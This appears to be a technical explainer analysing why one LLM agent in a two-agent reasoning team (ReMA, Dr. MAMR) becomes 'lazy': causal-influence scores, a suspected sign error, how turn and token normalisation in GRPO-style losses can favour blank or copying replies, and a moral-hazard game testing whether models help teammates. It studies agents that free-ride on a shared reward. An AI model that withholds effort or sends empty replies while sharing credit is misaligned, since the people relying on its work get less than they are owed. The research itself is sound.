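$$\Delta\ell_k = \log \pi_\theta(s_{k+1} \mid h_{\le k} \setminus s_k) - \log \pi_\theta(s_{k+1} \mid h_{\le k})$$

The log-probability of a message is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. When s_k is a reply by the reasoning agent, s_{k+1} is the meta-thinking agent's next message, so the calculation has to use the meta-thinking agent's prompt and copy of the conversation.

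The score is easier to understand with the subtraction the other way round:

$$D_k = \log \pi_\theta(s_{k+1} \mid h_{\le k}) - \log \pi_\theta(s_{k+1} \mid h_{\le k} \setminus s_k)$$

D_k is positive when the turn made the next message likelier. It is closely related to the KL divergence. If the partner could answer the same turn many times, the average of D_k over its answers would be exactly the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, this time for whole messages:

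$$\mathbb{E}_{s_{k+1}}\left[D_k\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_{\le k}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_{\le k} \setminus s_k)\big)$$

This holds if the partner's answers come from the same model and settings that produce the scores. A rollout contains only one of those answers, so a single D_k is a noisy estimate. It can be negative when the partner gives an answer that the turn made less likely.

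The wording adds more noise. If the partner repeats a phrase from the turn, hiding the turn can make that phrase very improbable. If the partner takes up the same idea in its own words, the difference may be much smaller. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the score over similar turns. They group each turn with all those whose Qwen2.5-0.5B vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to its own. If G(s_{i,k}) is the group for message k of rollout i, the causal influence is

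$$\mathrm{CI}(s_{i,k}) = \frac{1}{|G(s_{i,k})|}\sum_{s_{j,m}\,\in\,G(s_{i,k})} \Delta\ell_{j,m}$$

GRPO produces several rollouts for each question, so similar turns are often available without extra sampling. Suppose the same correction appears in three rollouts, with D values of 11, 4 and 6. Each version gets the average, 7, so none is rewarded merely because the other agent quoted it.

Averaging also discards information about the context. "Count the letters again" is useful after a wrong count and unnecessary after a right one, but both instances would fall in the same group. The similarity threshold can also group a correct result with a wrong one if the sentences differ by a single number.

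Zhang and colleagues call the measure "Shapley-inspired", after a method from game theory for dividing a shared payoff. A Shapley value averages the difference a participant makes across every possible combination of the other participants. The Dr. MAMR score always leaves the other earlier turns visible and averages over similar turns in different conversations. It also measures how predictable the next message is, whereas a Shapley value for a team would normally divide the team's result.

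### Three replies with invented numbers

In three hypothetical versions of the ELLIPSE conversation, the meta-thinking agent has already written its wrong count of 2520. The reasoning agent then corrects the count in one version, sends a blank message in another, and repeats the calculation in the third. All numbers in the table are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Reply by the reasoning agent | Partner's next message | Log-probability, reply visible | Log-probability, reply hidden | Visible minus hidden (D) | Printed formula |
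|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful: "E also appears twice, so it is 1260." | "Right, the answer is 1260", with the finish tag | −4.0 | −15.0 | +11.0 | −11.0 |
| Empty | The finish tag | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Copying: "L appears twice, so it is 2520." | The finish tag | −0.3 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

Without the correction, the partner had little reason to write 1260, so hiding the reply makes its next message about 60,000 times less probable (e¹¹ ≈ 60,000). The blank reply makes hardly any difference. The copying reply raises the probability of the finish tag from 55% to 74%, perhaps because it looks like agreement, but the partner's original calculation is still visible and supports the same decision. The last two rows have the same value in the "hidden" column because the partner has the same information in both once the reply is hidden.

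### A sign error in the printed formula?

The last column has the opposite sign from what one would expect. The useful reply has the lowest score, although Dr. MAMR adds this score to a turn's advantage as a bonus. Dr. MAMR first rescales the scores and standardises them, as GRPO does with rewards, but neither step changes their order, so the useful reply still has the lowest score. If the three replies made up the whole batch, the standardised scores would be about −1.41 for the useful reply and +0.75 and +0.67 for the other two. With the weight of 0.1 that Zhang and colleagues use, the bonus would lower the useful reply's advantage by about 0.14 and raise the advantages of the empty and copying replies by about 0.07 each.

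The training code may have used the reverse order. Dr. MAMR includes another formula, which measures whether the reasoning agent benefits from discarding its earlier replies. That formula also subtracts the log-probability with everything visible from the log-probability with the replies hidden. The order is correct there, because a positive result means that hiding the replies made the final answer more likely. The influence formula may use the same order by mistake. Bogdan and colleagues subtract in the opposite order in their resampling measure, so a positive value means that a sentence made a later one more likely.

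Zhang and colleagues' results also fit the reverse order better. The influence of Dr. MAMR's reasoning agent rose during training, which would be surprising if the rule had penalised influential turns. But this evidence is indirect, because Dr. MAMR also changed the loss, and that change could have raised the agent's influence even if the sign was wrong.

No known correction or code release settles the question, and the abstract in the ICLR 2026 proceedings doesn't mention the formula. Anyone reimplementing the method should first check the formula against the final ICLR version, then test the code on a few turns like those in the table to confirm that a reply the partner clearly used scores higher than a blank one.

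### How influence changes during training

Zhang and colleagues first used causal influence to test whether laziness was present before training. They trained a ReMA team on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, had it solve problems from six other test sets, and measured the influence of each agent's turns. The meta-thinking agent dominated in the trained team but not in the untrained team with the same model and roles, so training probably caused the imbalance.

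They also tried stricter prompts that told the meta-thinking agent to leave the final calculation to its partner and the reasoning agent never to send a blank reply. The prompts alone did not restore the balance. An agent can obey a rule against blank replies and still have little influence if it just repeats what its partner wrote.

A second experiment tracked both agents' influence throughout the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. Under ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first, then fell steadily towards zero, while the meta-thinking agent's influence grew considerably. Someone who checked only the first few steps would have concluded that collaboration was improving. Under Dr. MAMR, both agents' influence increased.

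The curves for ReMA are stronger evidence than those for Dr. MAMR. ReMA's training rule doesn't include influence, so nothing directly pushed the reasoning agent's score down. Dr. MAMR includes influence in the reward, so a rise in influence doesn't show that the agents collaborate better. The agents' better test results are more relevant, though they reflect all of Dr. MAMR's changes together.

Values from different stages of training are also hard to compare, because the model being measured also supplies the probabilities. Reinforcement learning can make a model more certain of its next message in general, which changes the scale of the scores even if the agents divide the work as before. One possible check is to score conversations from every stage with a single fixed model, such as the untrained one. This would keep the scale constant, but it would measure how the turns affect that model's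 predictions, which may differ from their effect on the trained partner.

### When influence differs from usefulness

Neither measure uses the correct answer, so a confident mistake can score as high as a correct solution. In the Dr. MAMR version of the ELLIPSE conversation, the reasoning agent finds 1260 and its partner repeats it in the next message. If the reasoning agent had confidently reported 2520, the partner might have repeated that instead, and hiding the reasoning agent's message would have made the repetition just as improbable.

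A correct check can have almost no influence. Suppose the meta-thinking agent has the right answer and would finish with probability 0.80. The reasoning agent checks the solution, finds no mistake and writes "I checked, it holds", which raises the probability to 0.85. If the meta-thinking agent then finishes, D is log(0.85/0.80) ≈ 0.06. A reasoning agent that sent the same sentence without checking would get the same score. The two would differ in rollouts where the meta-thinking agent had made a mistake, so it makes sense to calculate influence separately for those rollouts and compare it with the correction rate.

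When one agent copies another, the copying reply scores low because its source remains visible. Bogdan and colleagues note more generally that their methods don't fully capture what each earlier passage contributes when any one of several would be enough to produce a later sentence. The copied message, however, can score very high, because the copy is easy to predict from its source and hard to predict without it. Suppose a copied paragraph has a log-probability of −4 with the source visible and −60 with it hidden. The source then gets a D of 56, five times that of the useful correction in the table, just because the partner repeated it. Some of the growth in the meta-thinking agent's influence under ReMA may have come from such copying rather than from better plans.

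Grouping can make this worse. A close copy and its source may well have a cosine similarity above 0.9, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe the groups as limited to one agent's turns. If the source, with a D of 56, and the copy, with a D of 0.3, formed a group, each would get the average of about 28, and copying would look like a major contribution. Restricting each group to turns by the same agent would prevent this.

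The training score also measures a turn's effect only on the next message, so a turn whose effect appears later in the conversation can look useless. In ReMA's ELLIPSE conversation, the meta-thinking agent's wrong calculation determined the final answer, but the next message was the blank reply. The calculation's score therefore depends on how much more likely it made that blank reply. The blank reply's score depends on its effect on the finish tag that followed, and the finish tag gets the credit for making the answer "2520" more likely. The answer has no score because no message follows it.

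Differences in message length make the agents' scores harder to compare. The printed formula adds the log-probabilities of all tokens in the next message without dividing by their number, so a turn can score higher because a long message follows it. In the Dr. MAMR version of the ELLIPSE conversation, the meta-thinking agent's first instruction precedes a 77-word reply, which precedes a 24-word summary. Dividing by the number of tokens would make the scores more comparable.

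Even then, the planner may have more influence than its partner when neither agent is lazy. Bogdan and colleagues found by resampling that planning sentences, and sentences in which the model doubted or revised its reasoning, affected the final answer more than calculations did. In one example, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, overlooking the leading zero in the binary form of 6. It then decided to convert the number to decimal, got 419,430, and from that reached the correct answer, 19. The decision to convert greatly increased the chance of success, and the later calculations largely followed from it.

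The ranking also depended on the method. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. These results concern sentences by a single model, but ReMA's prompts divide planning and calculation between its agents. It is therefore safer to compare the reasoning agent's influence with its own value before training than with its partner's influence.

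A low score can also result from the partner's behavior. If the meta-thinking agent has learned to finish after any reply, even an excellent correction will have little influence. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) reports a related problem in teams with a dedicated reviewer. Even when the reviewer is precise, the other agents may not act on its critiques. The experiments used 4,181 mathematics problems, with gpt-oss-120b in every role. On the harder problems, a team whose members discussed their solutions openly was more accurate than one with a planner, an executor and a reviewer.

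Researchers can test which agent is responsible by replacing the reasoning agent's reply with a good one, such as a correction written by the untrained model, and letting the meta-thinking agent continue. If the meta-thinking agent's next message uses the correction, it can still use help, and the original reply was probably the problem. If it ignores the correction, training has to change the meta-thinking agent too, because rewarding the reasoning agent for longer or better replies would not make its partner use them.

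## How the training loss can favour short, empty exchanges

Zhang and colleagues found it surprising that an agent would become lazy in a team like ReMA's, where the agents take turns. A blank reply becomes part of the conversation that the partner has to continue, so it can spoil everything that follows, and one would expect training to discourage it. They traced the problem to the turn normalisation factor, 1/T, in the training objective (the loss is the negative of this objective). The factor is meant to keep rollouts with many turns from dominating the update, but it also gives each turn of a short rollout more weight, and lazy rollouts tend to be short. They conclude that training reinforces lazy behaviour more than collaboration, even when both earn the same reward.

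### Theorem 1

They argue by comparing the sizes of two gradients. The gradient of an objective is a list of the rates at which the objective changes with each weight in the model. Training moves the weights in the direction of the gradient, so a larger gradient means a larger update.

Let Z_t be the gradient that comes from the reasoning agent's turn t, averaged over the tokens of that turn, before the turn normalisation. The turn's actual contribution is then g_t = Z_t/T. Now take two rollouts that continue the same conversation and earn the same reward, a short one (S) and a long one (L). Write κ for the ratio of their gradients before the division:

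$$\kappa = \frac{\lVert Z_t(L)\rVert}{\lVert Z_t(S)\rVert}$$

Theorem 1 states that if κ is smaller than T_L/T_S, the turn in the short rollout produces the larger update. The proof takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{\lVert g_t(S)\rVert}{\lVert g_t(L)\rVert} &= \frac{\lVert Z_t(S)\rVert / T_S}{\lVert Z_t(L)\rVert / T_L} \\
&= \frac{T_L}{T_S}\cdot\frac{\lVert Z_t(S)\rVert}{\lVert Z_t(L)\rVert} \\
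&= \frac{T_L}{T_S}\cdot\frac{1}{\kappa}
\end{aligned}$$

The last line is greater than 1 whenever κ < T_L/T_S. For example, if the short rollout has 2 turns and the long one has 6, T_L/T_S is 3. If the two gradients are equally long before the division, κ is 1. Each turn in the short rollout then has a weight of 1/2 and each turn in the long rollout a weight of 1/6, so the short rollout's update is three times as large. The long rollout would need a gradient three times as long for the updates to be equal.

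The proof leaves out clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and Zhang and colleagues don't report measured values of κ. A rollout of two turns and a rollout of six still have the same total weight, since 2 × 1/2 and 6 × 1/6 are both 1. The weights are unequal only for individual turns, such as the one in which the reasoning agent either sends a blank message or starts to work.

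### Why lazy rollouts are short

The theorem would explain laziness only if lazy rollouts have fewer turns, which they plausibly do. A real reply gives the meta-thinking agent something to respond to, such as an intermediate result to check or a case that its plan overlooked. After a blank reply, the agent can only repeat its request, carry on alone or finish. In ReMA's ELLIPSE conversation, it already had an answer when the blank reply arrived, and it finished at once. A copying turn has much the same effect, because the partner has already read its content.

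Zhang and colleagues checked this on ReMA's first 20 training steps, which they consider critical in shaping the agents' behaviour. Rollouts with lazy behaviour consistently had fewer turns on average than those without it. This result is more convincing because a single blank or trivial copy was enough for a rollout to count as lazy. Longer conversations have more opportunities for one, so by chance alone the lazy rollouts should have been longer.

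Still, this is a correlation, and blank replies may not have shortened the conversations. Easy questions need few turns and leave the reasoning agent little to add, so they could produce both short conversations and trivial replies. The shorter conversations could also have led to the blank replies, if the meta-thinking agent first learned to solve problems in one message and left the reasoning agent with nothing to do.

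Comparing only rollouts on the same question would remove the effect of difficulty. One could test whether blank replies themselves shorten conversations by replacing a blank with a real reply from the same model, letting the conversation continue, and counting the remaining turns. The data also don't include how often the lazy rollouts were correct, which matters more than their length.

### The sign of the update

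Theorem 1 is about the size of an update. Whether a larger update helps or harms the short rollout depends on the sign of the advantage. For advantages of +1 and −1, the weights in the example are:

| | Turn in the 2-turn rollout | Turn in the 6-turn rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | +1/2 | +1/6 |
| Both answers wrong | −1/2 | −1/6 |

Under Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the short rollout's turn gets a larger update than the long rollout's, whether the update is positive or negative. If both answers are right, training therefore reinforces the short rollout's turn more, as they argue. If both are wrong, training discourages that turn more, but they write that the shorter rollout "is penalized less", which contradicts the theorem.

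An earlier analysis of the same kind of division makes the mistake easier to see. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined how GRPO divides the loss for a single model's response by the number of tokens in it. Correct responses receive larger updates per token when they are short, so the model comes to favour brevity in them. The division also reduces the penalty per token on long incorrect responses, so the model comes to favour length when it answers incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues correctly describe this result in the same passage as favouring "shorter correct answers or unnecessarily long incorrect ones", but don't apply it to turns.

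They also argue that the bias is much more pronounced for turns than for tokens, because a rollout has far fewer turns than tokens. But the theorem depends on the ratio of the two lengths, and two turns against six gives the same factor of 3 as 200 tokens against 600. Whether the bias is stronger for turns depends on how much turn counts vary in relative terms, which can't be inferred from a small average.

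Theorem 1 seems to have no published reply. The abstract in the ICLR 2026 proceedings mentions only a theoretical analysis of why lazy behaviour "naturally arises".

### What happened when researchers removed the length division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also derived what the objective should look like. If R is the reward of a response with tokens o_1, o_2 and so on, the gradient of the expected reward is

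$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,(R - B)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_t)\right]$$

where B is a baseline, such as the group's average reward. No division by length appears in it. The baseline does no harm because probabilities always add up to 1. Making one token likelier makes the others less likely, so the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero, and subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the expected update. Dividing by length spoils this cancellation, because the length depends on what the model wrote. The same applies to a conversation whose number of turns depends on the replies.

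The proposed remedy, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. The experiment compared it with ordinary GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and questions from MATH. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Once the reward's rise slowed, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, whose incorrect responses on the test sets were also much shorter. The experiment can't separate the effects of removing the two divisions, but one would expect removing the division by length to shorten incorrect responses.

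Other work on single models supports the same pattern. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that, with a simpler fine-tuning method, training on both correct and incorrect responses gave longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reported that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO's averaging tended to write longer responses when wrong than when right.

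*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) concludes that on hard training questions, where most rollouts are wrong, the division should push towards longer responses until the model solves the majority. If the same holds for turns, a ReMA team starting on hard problems should learn to talk more, but Zhang and colleagues observed the opposite.

But that argument leaves out the size of the advantages. When 15 of 16 rollouts are wrong, each wrong one has an advantage of only about −0.26, and together they balance the +3.9 of the one correct rollout. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly considers the length bias in GRPO fairly harmless, because the contributions of right and wrong samples are roughly balanced.

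A bias can also be real but have little to do with the result it is meant to explain. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared how much correct and incorrect samples contribute to training, and found the same performance trends when it repeated the comparison with the length bias removed.

### Two ways to open a conversation

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the turn normalisation does on average if right and wrong answers pull in opposite directions. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the papers on length bias present this calculation.

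Suppose that the first exchange can go in one of several ways, called openings here. Opening k leads to a correct answer with probability a_k, and the rollout then always has T_k turns. Let m be the average accuracy on the question. A correct rollout has a reward of 1, which is 1 − m above the average, and a wrong one is m below it. After the division by T_k, the average push on opening k is

$$u_k = \frac{a_k(1-m) - (1-a_k)\,m}{T_k} = \frac{a_k - m}{T_k}$$

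Division by the standard deviation would rescale every push on the question by the same factor, so the formula omits it.

With only two openings, the average accuracy lies between theirs, so the more accurate opening gets a positive push and the less accurate one a negative push, whatever their turn counts. Suppose an opening with a blank reply is right 60% of the time and takes 2 turns, while an opening with real work is right 70% of the time and takes 6. If both are equally common, the average accuracy is 65%. The blank opening gets a push of −0.05/2 = −0.025, and the working one gets +0.05/6 ≈ +0.008. Without dividing by the number of turns, the pushes would be −0.05 and +0.05. The division reduces the gap between them to a third, so the team still learns to do real work, but more slowly.

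If the two openings were equally accurate, both pushes would be zero. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which two actions earn equal rewards and the model comes to prefer the one with fewer turns. This does happen in a single group where both answers happen to be right, but over many groups the short opening's larger rewards and larger penalties cancel out.

### When the short opening gains most

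The result changes when a third, much worse opening lowers the average. Suppose it is right only 20% of the time and takes 4 turns, and that all three openings are equally likely. The average accuracy is now 50%:

| Opening | Correct | Turns | Push without the division | Push with the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor plan | 20% | 4 | −0.3 | −0.075 |
| Short, with a blank reply | 60% | 2 | +0.1 | +0.05 |
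| Long, with real work | 70% | 6 | +0.2 | +0.033 |

Both good openings are above average, and the long one should gain most because it is more accurate. It does so without the division, but the division gives more credit to the short one, which then gains most. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds here.

But the effect removes its own cause. As the poor plan becomes rarer, the average accuracy rises and the short opening's lead shrinks. The two good openings get equal pushes when

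$$\frac{0.6 - m}{2} = \frac{0.7 - m}{6}$$

which gives m = 0.55. If the good openings are still about equally common, the average reaches this value when the poor plan's share has fallen from 33% to about 22%. After that the long opening gains more, and once the poor plan has gone, only the two openings of the earlier example remain and accuracy decides.

The temporary lead is also small. If each opening has one adjustable score and training follows the average updates in small steps, the short opening never becomes more than about 5% more likely than the long one. With other numbers the lead could be larger or last longer, especially if the model keeps finding new ways to fail. A real run also learns from samples, so chance can make an opening so rare that it no longer appears among the 16 rollouts, and training then can't bring it back by rewarding it.

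The example simplifies in other ways. It treats a conversation as a single choice, leaves out clipping, and ignores that a change in the weights on one question affects the model's behaviour on others. It also gives each opening a fixed number of turns, which matters a great deal. Suppose instead that conversations with a blank take 2 turns when they succeed and 6 when they fail, perhaps because the meta-thinking agent notices that something is wrong and keeps trying. With an accuracy of 50% on a question whose average is also 50%, the push is

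$$0.5 \times \frac{0.5}{2} - 0.5 \times \frac{0.5}{6} \approx +0.083$$

An equally accurate opening that always takes 4 turns gets a push of zero. The blank opening now gains without being any more accurate, because its successes are weighted more heavily than its failures. Nobody has reported whether ReMA's lazy rollouts follow this pattern, but comparing the turn counts of correct and incorrect lazy rollouts would show whether they do. If lazy rollouts are short mainly when they are wrong, the turn normalisation discourages them.

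### Choices later in the conversation

Theorem 1 compares rollouts that share a prefix, meaning everything written before they diverge. The shared prefix creates another case in which the division can favour a blank. The advantage compares a rollout with the average for the *question*, but the partner's message may already have made success much more or less likely than that average before the reasoning agent replies.

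Suppose the meta-thinking agent attempts the whole problem in its first message and gets it right in half of all rollouts. The team then succeeds 90% of the time if that solution was right and 10% of the time if it was wrong, whether the reasoning agent sends a blank message or checks the solution. The average success rate is therefore 50% in both cases, but the rollout lasts 2 turns if the reasoning agent sends a blank message and 4 if it checks.

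After a correct solution, the blank reply gets a push of 0.4/2 = +0.2 and the check gets 0.4/4 = +0.1, so training favours the blank reply. After a wrong solution, the signs reverse to −0.2 and −0.1, so training favours the check. Without the division, both replies would get the same push in each case.

What the reasoning agent learns then depends on whether the model can tell correct solutions from wrong ones. If it can, the agent leaves its turn blank after correct solutions and keeps working after wrong ones, which is economical rather than lazy. If it can't, the two pushes on the blank cancel, however often the partner is right. If checking sometimes corrects a wrong solution, as it should, it gives higher accuracy overall than the blank, and the average push favours checking.

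The division can therefore train an agent to be silent where silence is harmless. This alone doesn't explain the ELLIPSE conversation, in which the reasoning agent was silent after a wrong solution, but it could if, for example, the habit spreads from easy problems to harder ones. Shared weights make this possible, since a model that has become more likely to send blanks after one kind of message may also send them after others. Zhang and colleagues didn't test for this. They found that test scores fell when they put the turn normalisation back into Dr. MAMR, so the normalisation may well do harm, but the scores aren't enough to tell how.

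### The weight of a single token

ReMA's objective also averages over the tokens in each turn, and this average may favour or penalise blank messages far more strongly than the turn normalisation does. The reasoning agent sends a blank message when the first token it generates is the end-of-message marker.

A blank turn contains only the marker, so that one token gets the turn's whole weight. In a rollout with 2 turns and an advantage of +1, the marker's weight is 1/2, while the first token of a 200-token reply has a weight of 1/400. This is a factor of 200, compared with the factor of 3 that turn normalisation produced between rollouts of 2 and 6 turns.

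Dr. MAMR removes the turn normalisation but keeps the average over tokens. The two weights become 1 and 1/200, which still differ by a factor of 200. In the example with the correct solution and an average accuracy of 50%, the blank's token gets a push of +0.4 and the first word of a 200-token check gets +0.002. Zhang and colleagues mention the average over tokens only to distinguish their analysis from Dr. GRPO, and don't discuss its effect on empty turns.

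In a rollout that scores below average, the blank's token also gets 200 times the penalty. If blanks lower accuracy overall, training with this average should remove them faster. The average becomes dangerous when blanks appear mostly in successful rollouts, for instance on easy questions that the meta-thinking agent can solve alone.

Two things limit the effect. As a blank becomes likely, its gradient shrinks because little probability is left to gain. Clipping also stops reinforcing blanks sooner than long replies. Wan and colleagues clip the turn-level ratio, which for a blank depends on a single token. If the probability of a blank rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the ratio is 1.25, which is outside a band from 0.8 to 1.2, so further updates from that batch no longer reinforce it. The same change in the first word of a 200-token reply would barely move that turn's ratio. But clipping only limits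 how much one batch can raise the probability of a blank, since the ratio starts at 1 again with the next batch.

Clipping could also disturb the balance between right and wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* finds that the length bias is stronger in GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes and clips one ratio per response, which greatly increases the share of clipped tokens. ReMA clips whole turns, a level between GRPO's single tokens and GSPO's whole responses, and nobody has measured how this affects blanks.

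Other objectives don't give a blank this extra weight. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, adds up the contributions of all tokens in a group of responses and divides by the group's total number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} n_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} C_{i,j}$$

Here n_i is the number of tokens in response i, and C_{i,j} is the contribution of its j-th token. The marker that ends a blank message then counts as much as any other token. However, long messages have more influence on the update, which Wan and colleagues wanted to avoid when they averaged within turns.

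The code may differ from the published formula. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined five open-source training programs for PPO, an older method whose objective does not divide by response length, and found that all five did so. One of them was verl, the framework that Zhang and colleagues used for Dr. MAMR. Anyone who trains a team can check this by printing the weight that the code gives to the first token of a blank reply and to the first token of a long reply in the same rollout. They can also check whether the end marker counts towards the loss. If the code leaves it out, a blank reply contains no tokens to update, so training can neither reinforce nor discourage it directly.

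## How a shared reward lets one agent contribute nothing

A loss that weighted every turn equally could still produce a lazy agent, because ReMA's reward doesn't depend on which agent solved the problem. Researchers had seen lazy agents years earlier in teams of game-playing agents, though the causes there were partly different.

### The original lazy agent

Sunehag and colleagues observed laziness when a single learner controlled two agents in a small maze, receiving both agents' observations and choosing both moves at once. They explain that once one agent has a useful policy, the other agent's exploration interferes with it and lowers the team reward, so training discourages the second agent from exploring.

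In an example from Hausknecht (2016), two football players share a reward for every goal, and one of them becomes the better scorer. Suppose the better player scores with 30% of shots and the other with 10%, and they shoot equally often. The average is 20%, so the weaker player's shots are 10 points below it and training makes them rarer. This helps the team at first, but a player who never shoots doesn't improve, so the team never finds out how well it could do with two good scorers.

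Giving each agent its own learner causes a different problem. Each agent in the maze could see only two squares to either side and four ahead, so it might be rewarded for something its partner did out of sight. Sunehag and colleagues expect both approaches to do worse in larger teams, because most of the reward is then unrelated to any one agent's actions and the number of joint moves grows exponentially. With five possible moves each, two agents have 25 combinations and ten agents have almost ten million.

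Their remedy, the value-decomposition network, splits the prediction of the team's reward into one part per agent:

$$Q(h^1,\dots,h^d,\,a^1,\dots,a^d) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{d} \tilde{Q}_i(h^i, a^i)$$

Here h^i is what agent i has observed so far, a^i is its action, and Q is the total reward that the team can expect. Training adjusts the parts only to make their sum match the team's reward. Suppose one agent can collect an apple worth 3 points and the other an apple worth 1. The possible totals are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the parts can add up to the right total in all four cases only if collecting the 1-point apple is worth 1 point to the agent that can reach it. That agent then has a reason to collect it, however well its partner does. In two-player mazes, this method did much better than either a single learner or two independent ones.

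The reward for a mathematics problem doesn't divide so easily between the agents. Suppose either agent can solve the problem alone, so the reward is 1 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. No sum of two separate values fits this reward, because an agent's work adds 1 to it when its partner is idle and nothing when its partner is working. If the partner almost always works, the fitted value of that agent's work falls towards zero.

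### When agents take turns

Agents in the maze moved at the same time and often couldn't see each other. In ReMA, each agent reads its partner's messages before it replies, so unseen actions can't explain why the reasoning agent falls silent. Reading the partner's work should also make contributing easier, since a reasoning agent can look for mistakes in a solution and leave a correct one alone.

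The football example still has a counterpart. The reasoning agent states the final answer, so it can replace its partner's correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose the meta-thinking agent solves a fraction a of the problems itself. When the reasoning agent works on its reply, it repairs a fraction f of the wrong solutions and spoils a fraction s of the right ones. Compared with a blank reply, working changes the team's success rate by

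$$\Delta = (1-a)\,f - a\,s$$

With f = 0.5 and s = 0.15, a reasoning agent whose partner is right 60% of the time raises the team's accuracy by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. If the partner is right 90% of the time, the same agent lowers the team's accuracy by 8.5 points, because there are fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers to spoil. Once the partner's accuracy a exceeds f/(f + s), about 77%, a blank reply earns a higher shared reward on average than reasoning, even if the loss treats all turns alike.

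This would fit the training run in which the reasoning agent's influence first rose slightly and then faded. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often ReMA's reasoning agent fixed or spoiled answers, so this explanation is a conjecture. Logging both rates from the start of training would test it.

### Effort with and without a price

In ReMA, a correct answer earns 1 whether the reasoning agent wrote 200 tokens or none. The reward doesn't distinguish a contribution from a blank, and the agent gains nothing by writing less. The terms "lazy" and "free-riding" suggest a different situation, in which an agent saves itself effort because contributing is a burden and the benefit goes mostly to others. Economists call that problem moral hazard when the others also can't observe the effort.

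If effort is penalized, an agent gets more reward by staying silent than by working, and reducing the penalty should make it work again. If effort isn't penalized and the partner would have succeeded anyway, the agent gets the same reward either way. Something else then has to determine whether it works, such as replies that spoil correct answers, the weights in the loss, or chance.

ReMA's length limits are a partial exception, because a long reply could use up space that the team needed to finish. Penalties for length or delay would discourage effort more directly. If success earned a reward of 1 and each token reduced it by 0.0005, a 200-token check would have to raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points to increase the expected reward. The team would then earn more on average by leaving out less useful checks.

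### A game in which helping costs something

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies the case where effort carries a penalty. Its text game arranges agents in a ring, with two in the main setting. Each agent chooses from a list of options with visible values. One option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which.

Before choosing, each agent either answers an easy question of its own or makes a query that reveals the unsafe option on its partner's list. An agent that made a query can then post an anonymous warning. Both agents then choose, and the team succeeds if each picks its most valuable safe option.

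An agent earns 0.35 for answering its own question, 0.15 for making the right final choice, and 0.50 if the team succeeds. A query costs 0.10 and also forfeits the 0.35, so its full price is 0.45. Malenfant's analysis assumes that the agents pass on warnings correctly and follow them, and that an agent without a warning chooses wrongly. One agent's payoffs are then:

| | Partner makes a query | Partner answers its own question |
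|---|---|---|
| Agent makes a query | 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 | 0.35 |

If the partner makes a query with probability p, the agent gains this much by making one too:

$$0.05\,p - 0.45\,(1-p) = 0.50\,p - 0.45$$

Helping therefore increases an agent's expected reward only if p is above 0.90. With a partner that helps 80% of the time, an agent loses 0.05 on average by helping, and with one that helps 95% of the time, it gains 0.025. Both agents do best when both help, but an agent that isn't almost certain its partner will help does better by not helping.

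If the penalty for a query is 0.20 instead, even complete trust isn't enough to keep both agents helping. Two helpers earn 0.45 each, more than the 0.35 they would earn by ignoring each other, but either could earn 0.50 by not helping while the other still does. This is free-riding in the strict sense, and in this game it occurs when the query penalty is between 0.15 and 0.30.

An agent in a larger team must be more confident that each teammate will help, because the team succeeds only if everyone does. If helping takes the original amount of effort, an agent in a team of ten benefits from it only if each of the other nine helps with a probability of at least 98.8%.

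The temptation to free-ride depends on each agent keeping its own 0.35 and losing reward for its own query. Suppose both agents instead received the average of their two payoffs. When the partner helps, an agent that also helps would raise the average from 0.20 to 0.55. When the partner doesn't, helping would lower it from 0.35 to 0.20. The expected gain from helping becomes 0.50p − 0.15, so helping is better when p is above 0.30. A fully shared reward removes most of the incentive to free-ride. ReMA's reward is fully shared, which is another reason moral hazard is a poor description of its lazy agents.

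### How language models played

Malenfant tested fourteen open-weight models and four commercial ones without training them on the game. GPT-5.6 Sol made a query at every opportunity and its teams always succeeded, while teams of Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 77.8% of the time. Fable 5 answered its own question 71.1% of the time, and its teams never succeeded. Eleven of the open-weight models did worse than making valid choices at random, which succeeded 11.7% of the time.

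Some of these failures came from formatting errors rather than incentives. When a model's output contained no readable action, the software treated it as an attempt to answer the agent's own question. Mistral NeMo 12B followed the required format in only 7.4% of cases, so its low query rate is weak evidence that it tends not to help.

The effect of query cost is clearer when the same model plays at different costs. Sol queried 98.9% of the time at a cost of 0.15 but 4.4% of the time at 0.40. Opus's rate fell from 100% at no cost to 13.3% at 0.40.

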